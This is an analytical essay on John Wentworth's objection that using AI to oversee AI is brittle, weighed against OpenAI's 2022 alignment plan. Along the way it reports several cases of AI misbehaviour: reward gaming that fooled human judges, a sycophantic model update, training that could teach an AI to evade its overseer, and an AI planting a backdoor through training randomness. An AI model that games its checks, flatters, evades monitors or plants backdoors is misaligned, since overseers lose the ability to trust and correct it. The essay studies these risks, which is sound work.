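# The objection that using AI systems to oversee AI systems is inherently unstable

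## What it means for one AI to oversee another, and OpenAI's plan of 2022

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks people cannot judge unaided. Most of its methods use one AI system to help supervise another. The helper might point out errors in the other system's work, argue against it in front of a human judge, watch it for signs of misbehaviour, or help design and train it. In August 2022 researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a research plan centred on this idea. Two months earlier the alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued in *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) that plans of this kind are brittle, because nobody can notice when the overseeing AI fails.

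An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. An overseer is any person or AI that judges, monitors or trains another AI system.

### Training by human judgement

At first, the overseers were people. The usual way to get their judgement into an AI system is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a score, but for many tasks a good score is hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way around this that the company developed with the AI laboratory DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. Software fitted a score to those choices, and the robot practised to raise that score. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices,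 which took the person less than an hour.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

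In that last step one AI is already judging another, and no person labels the 31,000 answers. Human judgement reaches the language model only through the earlier rankings, so if people rank bad answers highly because they look good, the model learns to write answers that look good.

This happened in one of the 2017 experiments, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human judges by putting its hand between the object and the camera. It happened again in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users, was probably part of the cause. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users.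 Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

Both mistakes were easy to correct once someone looked carefully. OpenAI fixed the robot by adding visual cues for depth. Mistakes are harder to correct when even a careful person can't see them.

### Where human judgement runs out

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to the software that runs a bank's payments. The change is 6,000 lines long and affects 80 files, and an engineer has to approve or reject it. She can run the tests and read the parts that look important, but she can't keep track of the whole change at once, and a single line may let an attacker in.

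Reviewers miss things in far smaller changes than this. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 developers a change of only five short files, with one bug planted in the first file and another in the last. The odds of spotting one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last, though position made no difference for the other. Reviewers of scientific papers miss errors too. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ a paper with nine major errors. The average reviewer found 2.58 of them, and short training courses barely helped.

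Those results are for single reviewers. A group would presumably catch more, but even large groups can miss flaws for decades. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. These finds are evidence of how much human review misses, and a strong reason to have an AI help with it.

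### OpenAI's plan

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, on 24 August 2022. They were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They wrote that nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. So their more modest goal was to build a system aligned and capable enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can, and have it work on the rest of the problem. The plan had three pillars.

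The first was human feedback, as in InstructGPT. Training InstructGPT took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training. Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the AI does. Their example of a task where this assumption fails was finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. They warned that on such tasks, models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

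The second pillar was to train AI systems that help people evaluate. OpenAI had already built a few. One summarised the chapters of a book so that a person could judge a summary of the whole, and another browsed the web for quotations relevant to a factual claim. A third wrote critiques of summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw these critiques noticed more flaws. All three systems assume that the help is easier to judge than the original work. The engineer may never find the dangerous line among 6,000, but if an assistant points to line 4,112 and explains the problem, she can probably tell whether the assistant is right.

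The third pillar, by far the most ambitious, was to train AI systems to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing what the AI produced, until the AI did "almost all of the cognitive labor". The AI systems would also work with people to make sure that their successors were better aligned than they were.

Leike, Schulman and Wu offered several reasons to trust an AI with alignment research. The research needs only a "narrower" system with human-level ability in the relevant fields, which they expected to be easier to align than a general or much smarter one. Much of the work is writing text and code, which does not require unrestricted internet access. And after their initial training, language models are not independent agents with their own goals. This last reason has held up least well. It described the raw models of 2022 well enough,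 but developers now train models to act on their own for long stretches, and Mythos Preview found security flaws, nearly all of them without human steering.

The second and third pillars both rest on the premise that checking a piece of work is substantially easier than producing it. This difference in difficulty is called the evaluation-generation gap. The plan depends on the gap being wide enough for people to oversee a large amount of AI work with a small amount of attention. Leike later defended the premise against critics.

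### Three ways to stretch a human judge

OpenAI named three techniques for supervising work that people cannot evaluate directly. All three date from 2018, and in 2022 OpenAI worked mainly on the first one it named.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train a first AI on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge a second AI on a harder task, then use the second to help with a third. For the payment software, the first AI might learn to explain what one function does. People could use those explanations to train a second AI to find faults that run across several files, then use the fault-finder to train a third to write the whole change. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The checks also have to cover everything. If nobody checks whether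 the new code writes card numbers to a log file, the AI that writes the code may do anything in that respect. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's small mistakes turn into larger ones as later AIs are trained. They argued that if there is a limit on how far errors grow, one can reason about the process as in a proof by induction, where each aligned AI helps to align the next.

Debate, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it, sets two AIs against each other. Both see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is whether the payment change is safe. The first AI answers yes. The second answers no and names a function that accepts unchecked input. The first replies that an earlier function does the checking, and the second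 gives a case in which the program skips that function. The engineer now has perhaps twenty lines to read and can settle the matter herself. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper describes as an empirical matter.

Irving and colleagues did have a mathematical reason for hope. They modelled the human judge as an algorithm that has to finish in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time). If this algorithm judges a single AI's answers directly, it can settle the problems in the class NP, those where a correct solution is quick to check. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, since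 real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms.

Iterated amplification trains an AI without an opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and assembles the answers. "Is this change safe?" might become "Which functions take input from outside?" and "Does each of them check its length?" The person and the copies together do somewhat better than the AI alone, so the AI is trained to give the team's answer in one step. The person then repeats the process with the improved AI. In the experiments, this worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program playing the person. Christiano and colleagues were clear that these results do not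 show whether people can break up real tasks in the same way.

### Four jobs for an AI

"Using AI to oversee AI" can refer to four roles, and Wentworth's objection does not apply equally to all of them.

An AI can be a research tool that the engineer uses to search old bug reports or draft a test, while she does the reviewing herself. In the comments under *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth wrote that AI research assistants have problems, but that his argument mostly doesn't apply to them because a human stays in the loop. He said his target was AI as the "primary mechanism" of alignment. He doubts whether research tools help enough. In a conversation published as Eli's *Discussion on utilizing AI for alignment* (2022), the day before OpenAI's plan came out, he agreed that weak AIs can help some, but thought that merely doubling researchers' productivity was very unlikely to decide the outcome.

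An AI can assist a human judge by listing possible problems with the change and leaving the decision to the engineer. This can be very useful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found that 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers had raised were correct. The engineer can check each point on the list, but it is harder for her to check whether the list is complete.

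An AI can act as a judge or monitor whose verdict takes effect without a person checking it. The reward model in InstructGPT does this, as does a program that automatically approves code changes. If that program misses a dangerous line in a change to a payment system, the line goes into the system.

Finally, an AI can design its successor. It might write the training code for next year's reviewing AI, or choose the examples the new system learns from. A fault at this stage can affect every change the successor reviews.

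OpenAI's plan involves all four roles, and the third pillar alone ranges from research tool to designer. The roles also change when people get busy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the proposed code changes, and each human reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Towards the end, the company began approving some changes automatically. The AI's role was shifting from assistant to judge, mostly because people had too much to read.

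The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But he and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and a flaw like the one in OpenBSD would not show up in it for years.

### What the plan's authors conceded

Leike, Schulman and Wu listed five limitations of their plan. They said OpenAI was underinvesting in robustness (making AI systems behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and in interpretability (working out what goes on inside them). They also said that aligning AGI might pose very different problems from aligning InstructGPT, in which case a sudden jump in the technology could make most of the lessons from InstructGPT useless. They thought the hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal, but that a good signal would be necessary anyway.

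The other two come closer to Wentworth's objection. One is that AI assistance could "scale up or amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant. Suppose the reviewing assistant is slightly bad at spotting timing errors, such as a program counting the money twice when two payments arrive at once. Every engineer who relies on it will tend to miss the same errors. If the company then trains its code-writing AI on those engineers' verdicts, it will penalize the AI for every kind of mistake except this one, and timing errors will become a systematic flaw in the code that the reviews don't reveal.

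The last limitation threatens the whole strategy, because aligning a model that can speed up alignment research may be no easier than aligning AGI itself. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that the least capable models that can help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". In that case, OpenAI would need to solve alignment before it could safely use the system that was supposed to solve it. They expected otherwise, for the reasons they had given about narrower systems, but they proposed no test a developer could use to determine which situation it was in.

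## The Godzilla argument, premise by premise

*Godzilla Strategies* takes its monsters from *The Slow Winter* (2013), a comic essay by James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft. The essay is about John, a chip designer who keeps shrinking transistors until they begin to switch at random. John finds several papers proposing that software detect the hardware's mistakes and rerun the faulty calculations. The idea appeals to him until he remembers that software barely works even on good hardware. Mickens wrote that relying on software to correct bad hardware is "like asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan", and that John would do better to stop shrinking his transistors.

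Several of Wentworth's readers pointed out that engineers use software to work around broken hardware all the time. But Wentworth applied the image to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a "maybe-somewhat-aligned" AI helps to design the next. Alignment researchers had already described several ways such plans might fail. One AI might become much more powerful than the other, or the two might reach an agreement. Their rivalry might also settle into a balance that is bad for people but that neither AI has a reason to leave. Wentworth thought these lists were useful for research but worried that they lead people to expect success once someone has dealt with every item.

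### The argument in four steps

Wentworth did not number his premises, but his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers use an AI overseer because they can't see the relevant problems without it.
2. So if the overseer fails, nobody notices, and nobody can correct the error.
3. Something that nobody foresaw will go wrong.
4. Therefore the plan fails by default.

An error is recoverable if someone notices it in time and can correct it. A plan is brittle if it fails completely when any part goes wrong. Wentworth thinks AI oversight is brittle because its errors are not recoverable, so the argument depends mostly on step 2.

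Step 1 fits the tasks OpenAI had in mind, which people can't judge unaided. It fits less well where people could find the problems but lack the time, as at the software company that He and colleagues followed. An engineer there could closely read fifty randomly chosen AI-approved changes each month, and would probably find out if the AI reviewer had been passing bad code. Sampling wouldn't help in the cases step 1 describes, where she couldn't recognise bad code even by reading it carefully.

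Even then, an overseer's failures may show up in other ways. A bank could plant fifty known flaws in its payment software and count how many the AI reviewer finds. Customers might complain that money has gone missing. Neither check is complete, since planted flaws resemble flaws that people already know about, and complaints arrive after the damage. Still, they show that step 2 is too strong as stated. People may have only weak or late evidence that an overseer has failed, and how much that matters depends on the harm done before they act. One commenter under *Godzilla Strategies* made a similar point about what "goes wrong" means. The error is certainly not recoverable if the AI kills everyone, but it may well be if the AI starts acting dangerously and people manage to shut it off.

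Wentworth defended step 2 at more length two months later, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, which works only if they can see the problems. He described a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback has the same effect on AI, because it removes the problems that people can see and favours whatever they systematically overlook. He added that this happens even with weak AIs, since the AI doesn't need to plan any deception.

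His other example there was leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. No short laboratory test would have revealed the harm it did to people's minds. Detecting that harm would have taken decades and a large population, which is more or less how people found out. The example supports Wentworth's claim that testing can miss a serious problem. It also shows that people can sometimes recover from such a problem, though late and after great harm.

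Step 3 is easy to grant if it means only that some mishap will occur, but a mishap in the overseen AI does harm only if it also gets past the overseer. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 changes to a bank's payment software, one in a thousand is dangerous, and the AI reviewer misses one dangerous change in ten. Then about ten of the 100 dangerous changes get through. The reviewer has worked well if the bank can repair the damage from those ten. But if a single dangerous change would destroy the bank, the reviewer has made almost no difference, because the chance of catching all 100 is about 1 in 38,000, assuming the misses are independent. So step 4 follows only if one missed failure, or a few, is enough to ruin everything.

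### Monitoring, debate and design

In the simplest of Wentworth's three cases, one AI monitors another. If the AI that reviews a bank's payment software approves a change with a flaw in it, the bank's records look the same as they would for a safe change. Wentworth explains this by returning to step 1, that people wanted the AI's help because they could not notice such problems themselves. The argument is strongest here, at least for flaws that random checks and tests with planted errors would also miss.

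Debate is harder to fit into the argument. Wentworth objected that people depend on the debating AIs to notice problems. If neither AI mentions the hole in the payment software, the engineer reads a debate about something else and approves the change. But one of the two AIs is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes, so the hole stays hidden only if that AI misses it or keeps quiet about it.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth described a debate that fails even though one of the AIs gives the right warning. A medieval lord watches an enemy's technician run water through a pile of dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord has never heard of gunpowder and would need to learn a great deal before he could tell which AI was right. He could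 test the powder, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard on the instructions of an AI he doesn't trust. Hearing the disagreement is still better than hearing no warning, because he can keep his distance from the powder until he learns more.

Wentworth argued that when one AI (the "parent") helps to build another (the "child"), people have no better test for misalignment in the child than they had for the parent, because they would already have used any better test on the parent. A commenter replied that the same test might pass the parent and fail the child, if the parent is aligned but not very capable and the child is capable but misaligned. That seems right, so people can notice some failures of this kind. But Wentworth's point still holds for any misalignment that the test can't detect in either system. If the parent also chose the child's training examples, a fault in the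 parent may have shaped the behaviour that the test misses.

### Why fixing the known problems is not enough

Wentworth asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo. Researchers want to summon Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla, and they explain their safeguards at length. The mayor can't think of any problem they haven't addressed, but Wentworth says the mayor should still refuse.

The reasoning behind this is better than the story makes it sound. A list of solved problems covers only the problems somebody thought of. With most technologies this doesn't matter much, because engineers fix the remaining problems when they appear in use. If errors are not recoverable, people have to deal with every serious problem in advance, including those nobody has thought of. Solving three more known problems makes the plan somewhat safer, but nobody can say how much of the total danger that removes.

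A commenter who had worked at Google for several years partly agreed with Wentworth, accepting that surprises are certain. Google builds very reliable systems out of somewhat unreliable machines, the commenter wrote, but "initially there are invariably failure modes you hadn't thought of". Engineers then do more work until the system can handle those too. At Google, though, a surprise usually means some lost work and a repair, and the engineers learn from it. Wentworth's argument holds only if people can't learn from the first surprise, either because they don't see it or because they don't survive it.

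### What Wentworth conceded in the comments

The post is short and was meant to start a discussion, during which Wentworth narrowed his claim. When one reader objected that somebody might find a strategy that isn't brittle, Wentworth answered that his actual claim was that plans to use AI to oversee AI are "brittle by default". For such a plan not to be brittle, something in it other than the AI overseer has to "do the hard part" of alignment. He wrote that developers could then probably add an AI overseer and still have a viable plan.

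A comment about nuclear reactors helps to show what he meant. The commenter wanted a reactor whose reaction depends on the water, so that losing the water ends the reaction, rather than a backup system that shuts the reactor down when the water stops flowing. An alarm may be a useful addition to such a reactor, but the reactor's safety doesn't depend on it.

For AI, Wentworth hoped that understanding would play this role. He said the situation would look much better if people knew Godzilla's "internals and psychology", what puts him to sleep, and how far tests on small lizards carry over to him. In the same discussion he considered combining AI overseers with excellent interpretability tools. He thought this plan might work, but that all of its robustness would come from the tools. The tools would probably make a plan without AI overseers work too, so the overseers would add little and might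 do harm by complicating the system.

This assumes that the tools work about equally well on every AI. Suppose instead that developers can use them to explain a small AI thoroughly but a large one hardly at all. Developers could then inspect a small overseer, gain some justified trust in it, and have it watch the large AI that they can't inspect. The overseer would add something that the tools alone could not provide. Wentworth could reply that a small overseer will miss what a large AI does, but that claim is about how capable the two systems are and doesn't follow from brittleness.

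He made his most generous concession, about research assistants, in reply to a suggestion that AI could help with interpretability. He called training one "magic black box" to explain what happens inside another a Godzilla strategy, because nobody has a built-in way to notice when the explaining box fails. But if people use AIs only as assistants and do the interpreting themselves, he said, the human in the loop makes it "basically not a Godzilla plan".

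### Does the argument apply to OpenAI's plan?

That concession is slightly at odds with what Wentworth wrote six months later. In December 2022, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, a post by a colleague of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asked readers for their views of OpenAI's plan. Wentworth answered with links to three of his posts. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* was his response to training on human feedback, another post was his response to debate, and *Godzilla Strategies* was his response to the 'use AI to aid AI alignment' part. He said the three posts covered only the most egregious problems with the plan.

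Yet OpenAI proposed to begin with research assistants and human reviewers, which sounds like what he had exempted. By the end of the plan, however, people's only role would be to review research they had not done and perhaps could not have done.

So the exemption covers the start of OpenAI's third pillar much better than the end. A researcher who uses an AI to find old papers will notice when the papers are irrelevant. If the AI instead gives her a finished but flawed proof that next year's system will be safe, she may approve it without seeing the mistake. She is in the loop both times, but her ability to notice errors protects the project in the first case, and Wentworth's phrase "human in the loop" doesn't quite express that.

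Wentworth made the point more clearly in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can draw them, but the client doesn't understand. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position. They don't know what to ask for or which answers make sense, and they don't recognise when the work has failed. Making the AI a better expert doesn't help much with that. He advised anyone hoping to outsource the problem to learn more about alignment first, since even partial understanding makes a client better at spotting bad work.

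This is a stronger objection to OpenAI's third pillar than *Godzilla Strategies* is, because it applies to human reviewers as well as AI overseers. It depends on how much easier it is to check research than to produce it, and OpenAI was optimistic about that. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth later accepted that people will need to hand some of the work to AI if powerful AI arrives soon. He still expected human understanding to be the main bottleneck, since somebody has to distinguish "slop from actual progress".

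### Brittle, unstable or merely risky

A plan is risky if it has a substantial chance of failing, and brittle if it is hard to recover when something goes wrong. A skilled tightrope walker without a net has a brittle plan, though on a calm day it may not be very risky. A company that lets an AI approve its code and reverses several bad changes a week has a risky process, but it isn't brittle, because the company can undo the mistakes. People who discuss this objection often use "brittle", "risky" and "unstable" interchangeably.

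An arrangement is unstable if small errors grow, as when a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. OpenAI's warning about amplified flaws describes one way AI oversight could be unstable in this sense. The reviewer that overlooks timing errors would do more harm with each round of training on its verdicts.

*Godzilla Strategies* argues that AI oversight is brittle. To show that it is inherently unstable, the paper would also need to argue that some process makes errors grow, and Wentworth's four steps don't include that argument. Developers need backups and ways to notice failure if the problem is brittleness, but if it is instability, they need to break the loop that makes errors grow, perhaps by keeping the overseer's verdicts out of training.

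### Isn't an overseer better than none?

Wentworth anticipated this question. He ended the post by asking readers to check whether someone had already written that Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla is better than Mega-Godzilla rampaging unchallenged, so that he would not have to answer it twenty times. His answer was "Because Tokyo still gets destroyed." He thought people were comparing an unchallenged Mega-Godzilla with a fight that goes exactly as planned, when they should consider the realistic world, in which something has gone wrong and monsters are rampaging anyway.

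A commenter replied that this considers only the worst case. The elaborate scheme has some probability of failing, and adding Godzilla might make disaster less likely overall even if the worst outcome stays just as bad. Let *p* be the chance that the main AI goes dangerously wrong, *m* the chance that the overseer misses this, and *c* the extra chance of disaster that the overseer adds. The chance of disaster is *p* without the overseer and roughly *p* × *m* + *c* with it, so the overseer helps as long as *c* is smaller than *p* × (1 − *m*). If *p* is 20% and *m* is 50%, the overseer would have to add ten percentage points to the risk of disaster to cancel its benefit.

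The commenter is right on this point. Wentworth's answer holds only if *m* is close to 100% for the failures that matter, or if *c* is large. He gave reasons to worry about both but didn't estimate either.

The size of *c* depends on what the overseer can do. In *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* (2022), a reader suggested building many different AGIs in the hope that the aligned ones would overcome the rest. One reply estimated that humanity would have an almost 10% chance of survival with a single AGI that was 10% likely to be aligned, but about zero with a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones. Another warned that the AGIs might go to war, and that a misaligned one might torture people to blackmail an aligned one. Both replies are guesses, but they show how adding an AI that can fight could make matters worse.

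The most useful proposal in the comments took away almost all of the overseer's power. The overseer would watch the main AI and output only a yes or a no, and a machine would shut the main AI down if the output was yes. The commenter compared this to cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying him to Mega-Godzilla with his jaws around the larger monster's neck, so that all he can do is bite. People are no worse off than without the overseer if it misses a problem, and if it catches one, they have a chance to find out what went wrong and fix it. In practice, the commenter expected each overseer to report a level of concern, and the main AI would shut down if one overseer reported a high level or several reported moderate levels.

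At the bank, this would be an AI that can't write or edit code but can stop the payment system from installing a change. It might block harmless changes, including urgent repairs, but it couldn't do much other damage. Whether it was aligned also wouldn't matter much, because if it failed to block a harmful change, the bank would be no worse off than without an overseer.

When the commenter pressed Wentworth on what he was objecting to, he limited his target to AI as the "primary mechanism" of alignment. He added that more safeguards reduce the chance of failure only if they are guaranteed not to increase it. He didn't argue that the shutdown signal would be useless, so it can still serve as an extra precaution. It takes little effort and sometimes works, and a developer who would run the main AI anyway should probably have one.

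The remaining drawbacks come mostly from how people use it. The commenter who proposed the signal conceded that someone might overestimate the protection and become more reckless. Suppose the developers in the example above trust their overseer and so run a more powerful AI, for which *p* is 45% instead of 20%. Even with *c* at zero, the chance of disaster is now 22.5%, slightly higher than the 20% with the weaker AI and no overseer. An overseer therefore looks attractive if the dangerous AI is coming anyway. But if developers would build that AI only because they have an overseer, they should compare the plan with not building it, which was Mickens's advice about the transistors.

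The commenter also worried about what developers do after the overseer catches something. If they only retrain the main AI until the alarms stop, they may teach it to evade the overseer and gradually lose their warning system. They would see fewer alarms without knowing whether the danger had fallen. If they instead stop and investigate, they learn something from each alarm.

Specialists in nuclear security have had a similar argument about guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might produce less security. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, described further harmful effects, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cited interviews suggesting that these had occurred at some plants. But he concluded that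 such effects show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same seems true of AI overseers with very limited powers. For them, *c* is probably not zero, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefit.

### Does it work only by intuition, and would it condemn every plan?

Several readers complained that the post used monsters in place of an argument. One called the term "Godzilla strategies" loaded language and asked whether people should also refrain from summoning Batman, in case they summon Godzilla by mistake. The same reader noted that nobody designed Godzilla, whereas people build language models and can make them narrow. Wentworth invited this complaint by writing that the mayor's intuition is right even if the mayor can't put the reasons into words. A researcher with a good plan has no way to answer that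 claim.

The four steps apply just as well to a dull program that approves code, provided that people can't tell when it fails. The Godzilla image adds the suggestion that the overseer is itself enormously dangerous. That may be true of an AI that is as capable as the one it watches and free to act in the world, but it is plainly false of an overseer that can only send a shutdown signal.

The other, more serious complaint came from a commenter who wrote that these seemed to be "universal arguments against any kind of solution at all". It was as if a critic kept telling someone trying to build a safe aeroplane that it would crash if anything went wrong.

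Aeroplanes are a poor example for the commenter's purpose. An airliner can lose an engine and still land, and when one crashes, investigators study the wreckage and the next aircraft is safer. Wentworth can therefore approve of aeroplanes without contradicting himself. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* covers a related objection under the heading "Does This Prove Too Much?" The objection is that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replied that hidden problems do lead to disasters, but that it is hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities.

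This answer saves the argument but limits its full force to AIs powerful enough that their first serious failure could leave no one to learn from it. Bad oversight of a payment system can cost a bank a fortune, and the bank may not learn why for years, but other people will be around to learn from the failure. That leaves a period when AIs are capable enough to help with alignment and their failures are still survivable. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) discusses a related question, whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it fully accepts correction. The author has doubts, and thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

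For AIs beyond that stretch, the commenter has a point. Wentworth hopes to understand AI systems well enough to control them, but if researchers misread what is happening inside a superintelligent AI, they may not notice their own mistake any more than they would notice an overseer's. Wentworth would say that real understanding provides many independent checks, so that one mistake doesn't ruin everything. That is a good reason to prefer it, but supporters of AI oversight say the same about using many overseers. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) accepts the general conclusion. It argues that AI safety works as a normal science for current systems, where researchers can experiment and get feedback, but that nobody can measure progress towards aligning a superintelligent AI. If so, every plan lacks that feedback, and replacing the AI overseer with a human one would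 not supply it.

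## Whether people can check what an AI assistant tells them

Wentworth's argument depends on the claim that nobody notices when an AI overseer fails. The usual reply is that people can notice, because checking an AI's work takes much less effort than producing it. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) makes this case in the most detail. It came out about four months after OpenAI's plan.

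Leike wrote that people have to mistrust what the AI does and "discard it if we can't rigorously evaluate it". If an engineer can't establish that an AI's change to a bank's payment software is safe, for example, she rejects it, and the bank loses the change and an afternoon of her time. Leike thought this rule would let people get useful research out of an AI that isn't fully aligned. It could work even if the AI doesn't report flaws it knows of, provided that people have some other way to find them.

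This rule answers Wentworth directly, because it turns a hidden failure into wasted work. But it only helps if checking is easy enough that a useful amount of work is left, and if the engineer knows when she hasn't really checked. The second condition causes most of the trouble, though Leike wrote mostly about the first.

### Leike's examples

Some of Leike's evidence comes from computer science. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that solving some problems in the class NP takes much longer than checking a solution. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one.

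Leike found the same pattern in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare two phones they couldn't build. Companies put far less effort into judging an employee's work than the employee puts into doing it, and Leike argued that if those judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better.

In most of these cases, people find out by seeing what happens, such as whether the ball goes in or the phone's battery dies at noon. Leike also mentioned nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test at home, and said that sellers often flood such markets with poor goods. A claim that next year's AI will be safe is more like a claim about a supplement than one about a phone, because people want to know whether it's true before they use the product.

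Academic research is the closest of Leike's examples to the work OpenAI wanted to automate. He relied on an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). In 2021 the organisers sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, without telling the reviewers. Leike pointed out that a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on whether it belonged among the few chosen for a talk or a "spotlight". He called this an incredibly high rate of agreement.

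The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, and the 94% is almost no evidence of consistency. The committees accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so two committees deciding by lottery would have agreed about 65% of the time. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. For talks and spotlights, one set of committees picked 29 of 882 papers and the other picked 25, with three in common. If each set had picked 3% of the papers at random, they would also have agreed about 94% of the time, because most papers would have been picked by neither. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that the real committees disagreed on these picks only 8% less than chance.

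So reviewers recognise acceptable papers somewhat better than a lottery would, but they barely agree about which papers stand out. Part of the reason for this low agreement may be that organisers choose talks for their broad appeal as well as their quality. Still, the evidence raises doubts about a plan that relies on people to pick out the few ideas that matter from a large amount of competent-looking research. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

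### The exceptions Leike granted

Leike named several tasks for which checking is harder than doing. You can sign your name in a second, but a stranger may need an expert to tell whether the signature is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Engineers normally find out whether a program works by running it, but if they fear that an AI has hidden an attack in it, they have to read it first. Leike warned that rewriting the program from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

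His most important exception was work designed to fool the checker. For example, an AI that controls the random numbers used to train a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off. The training code can look faultless, so a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve it even after reading it carefully.

The discard rule doesn't help her, because it only covers work that people know they can't judge, and she believes she has rigorously evaluated the code. People can wrongly believe they have judged something properly even when nobody is deceiving them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

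### How Leike's answers bear on the Godzilla argument

The second half of Leike's essay answers objections to OpenAI's plan. The objections don't include *Godzilla Strategies* by name, but one of his answers comes close to agreeing with it and makes more or less the same point as Wentworth's step 2. Some people hope that an AI trained on tasks people can judge will keep behaving well on tasks they can't. Leike wrote that developers who mainly rely on this are "flying blind", because they can't know whether it is still working, "potentially until it's far too late".

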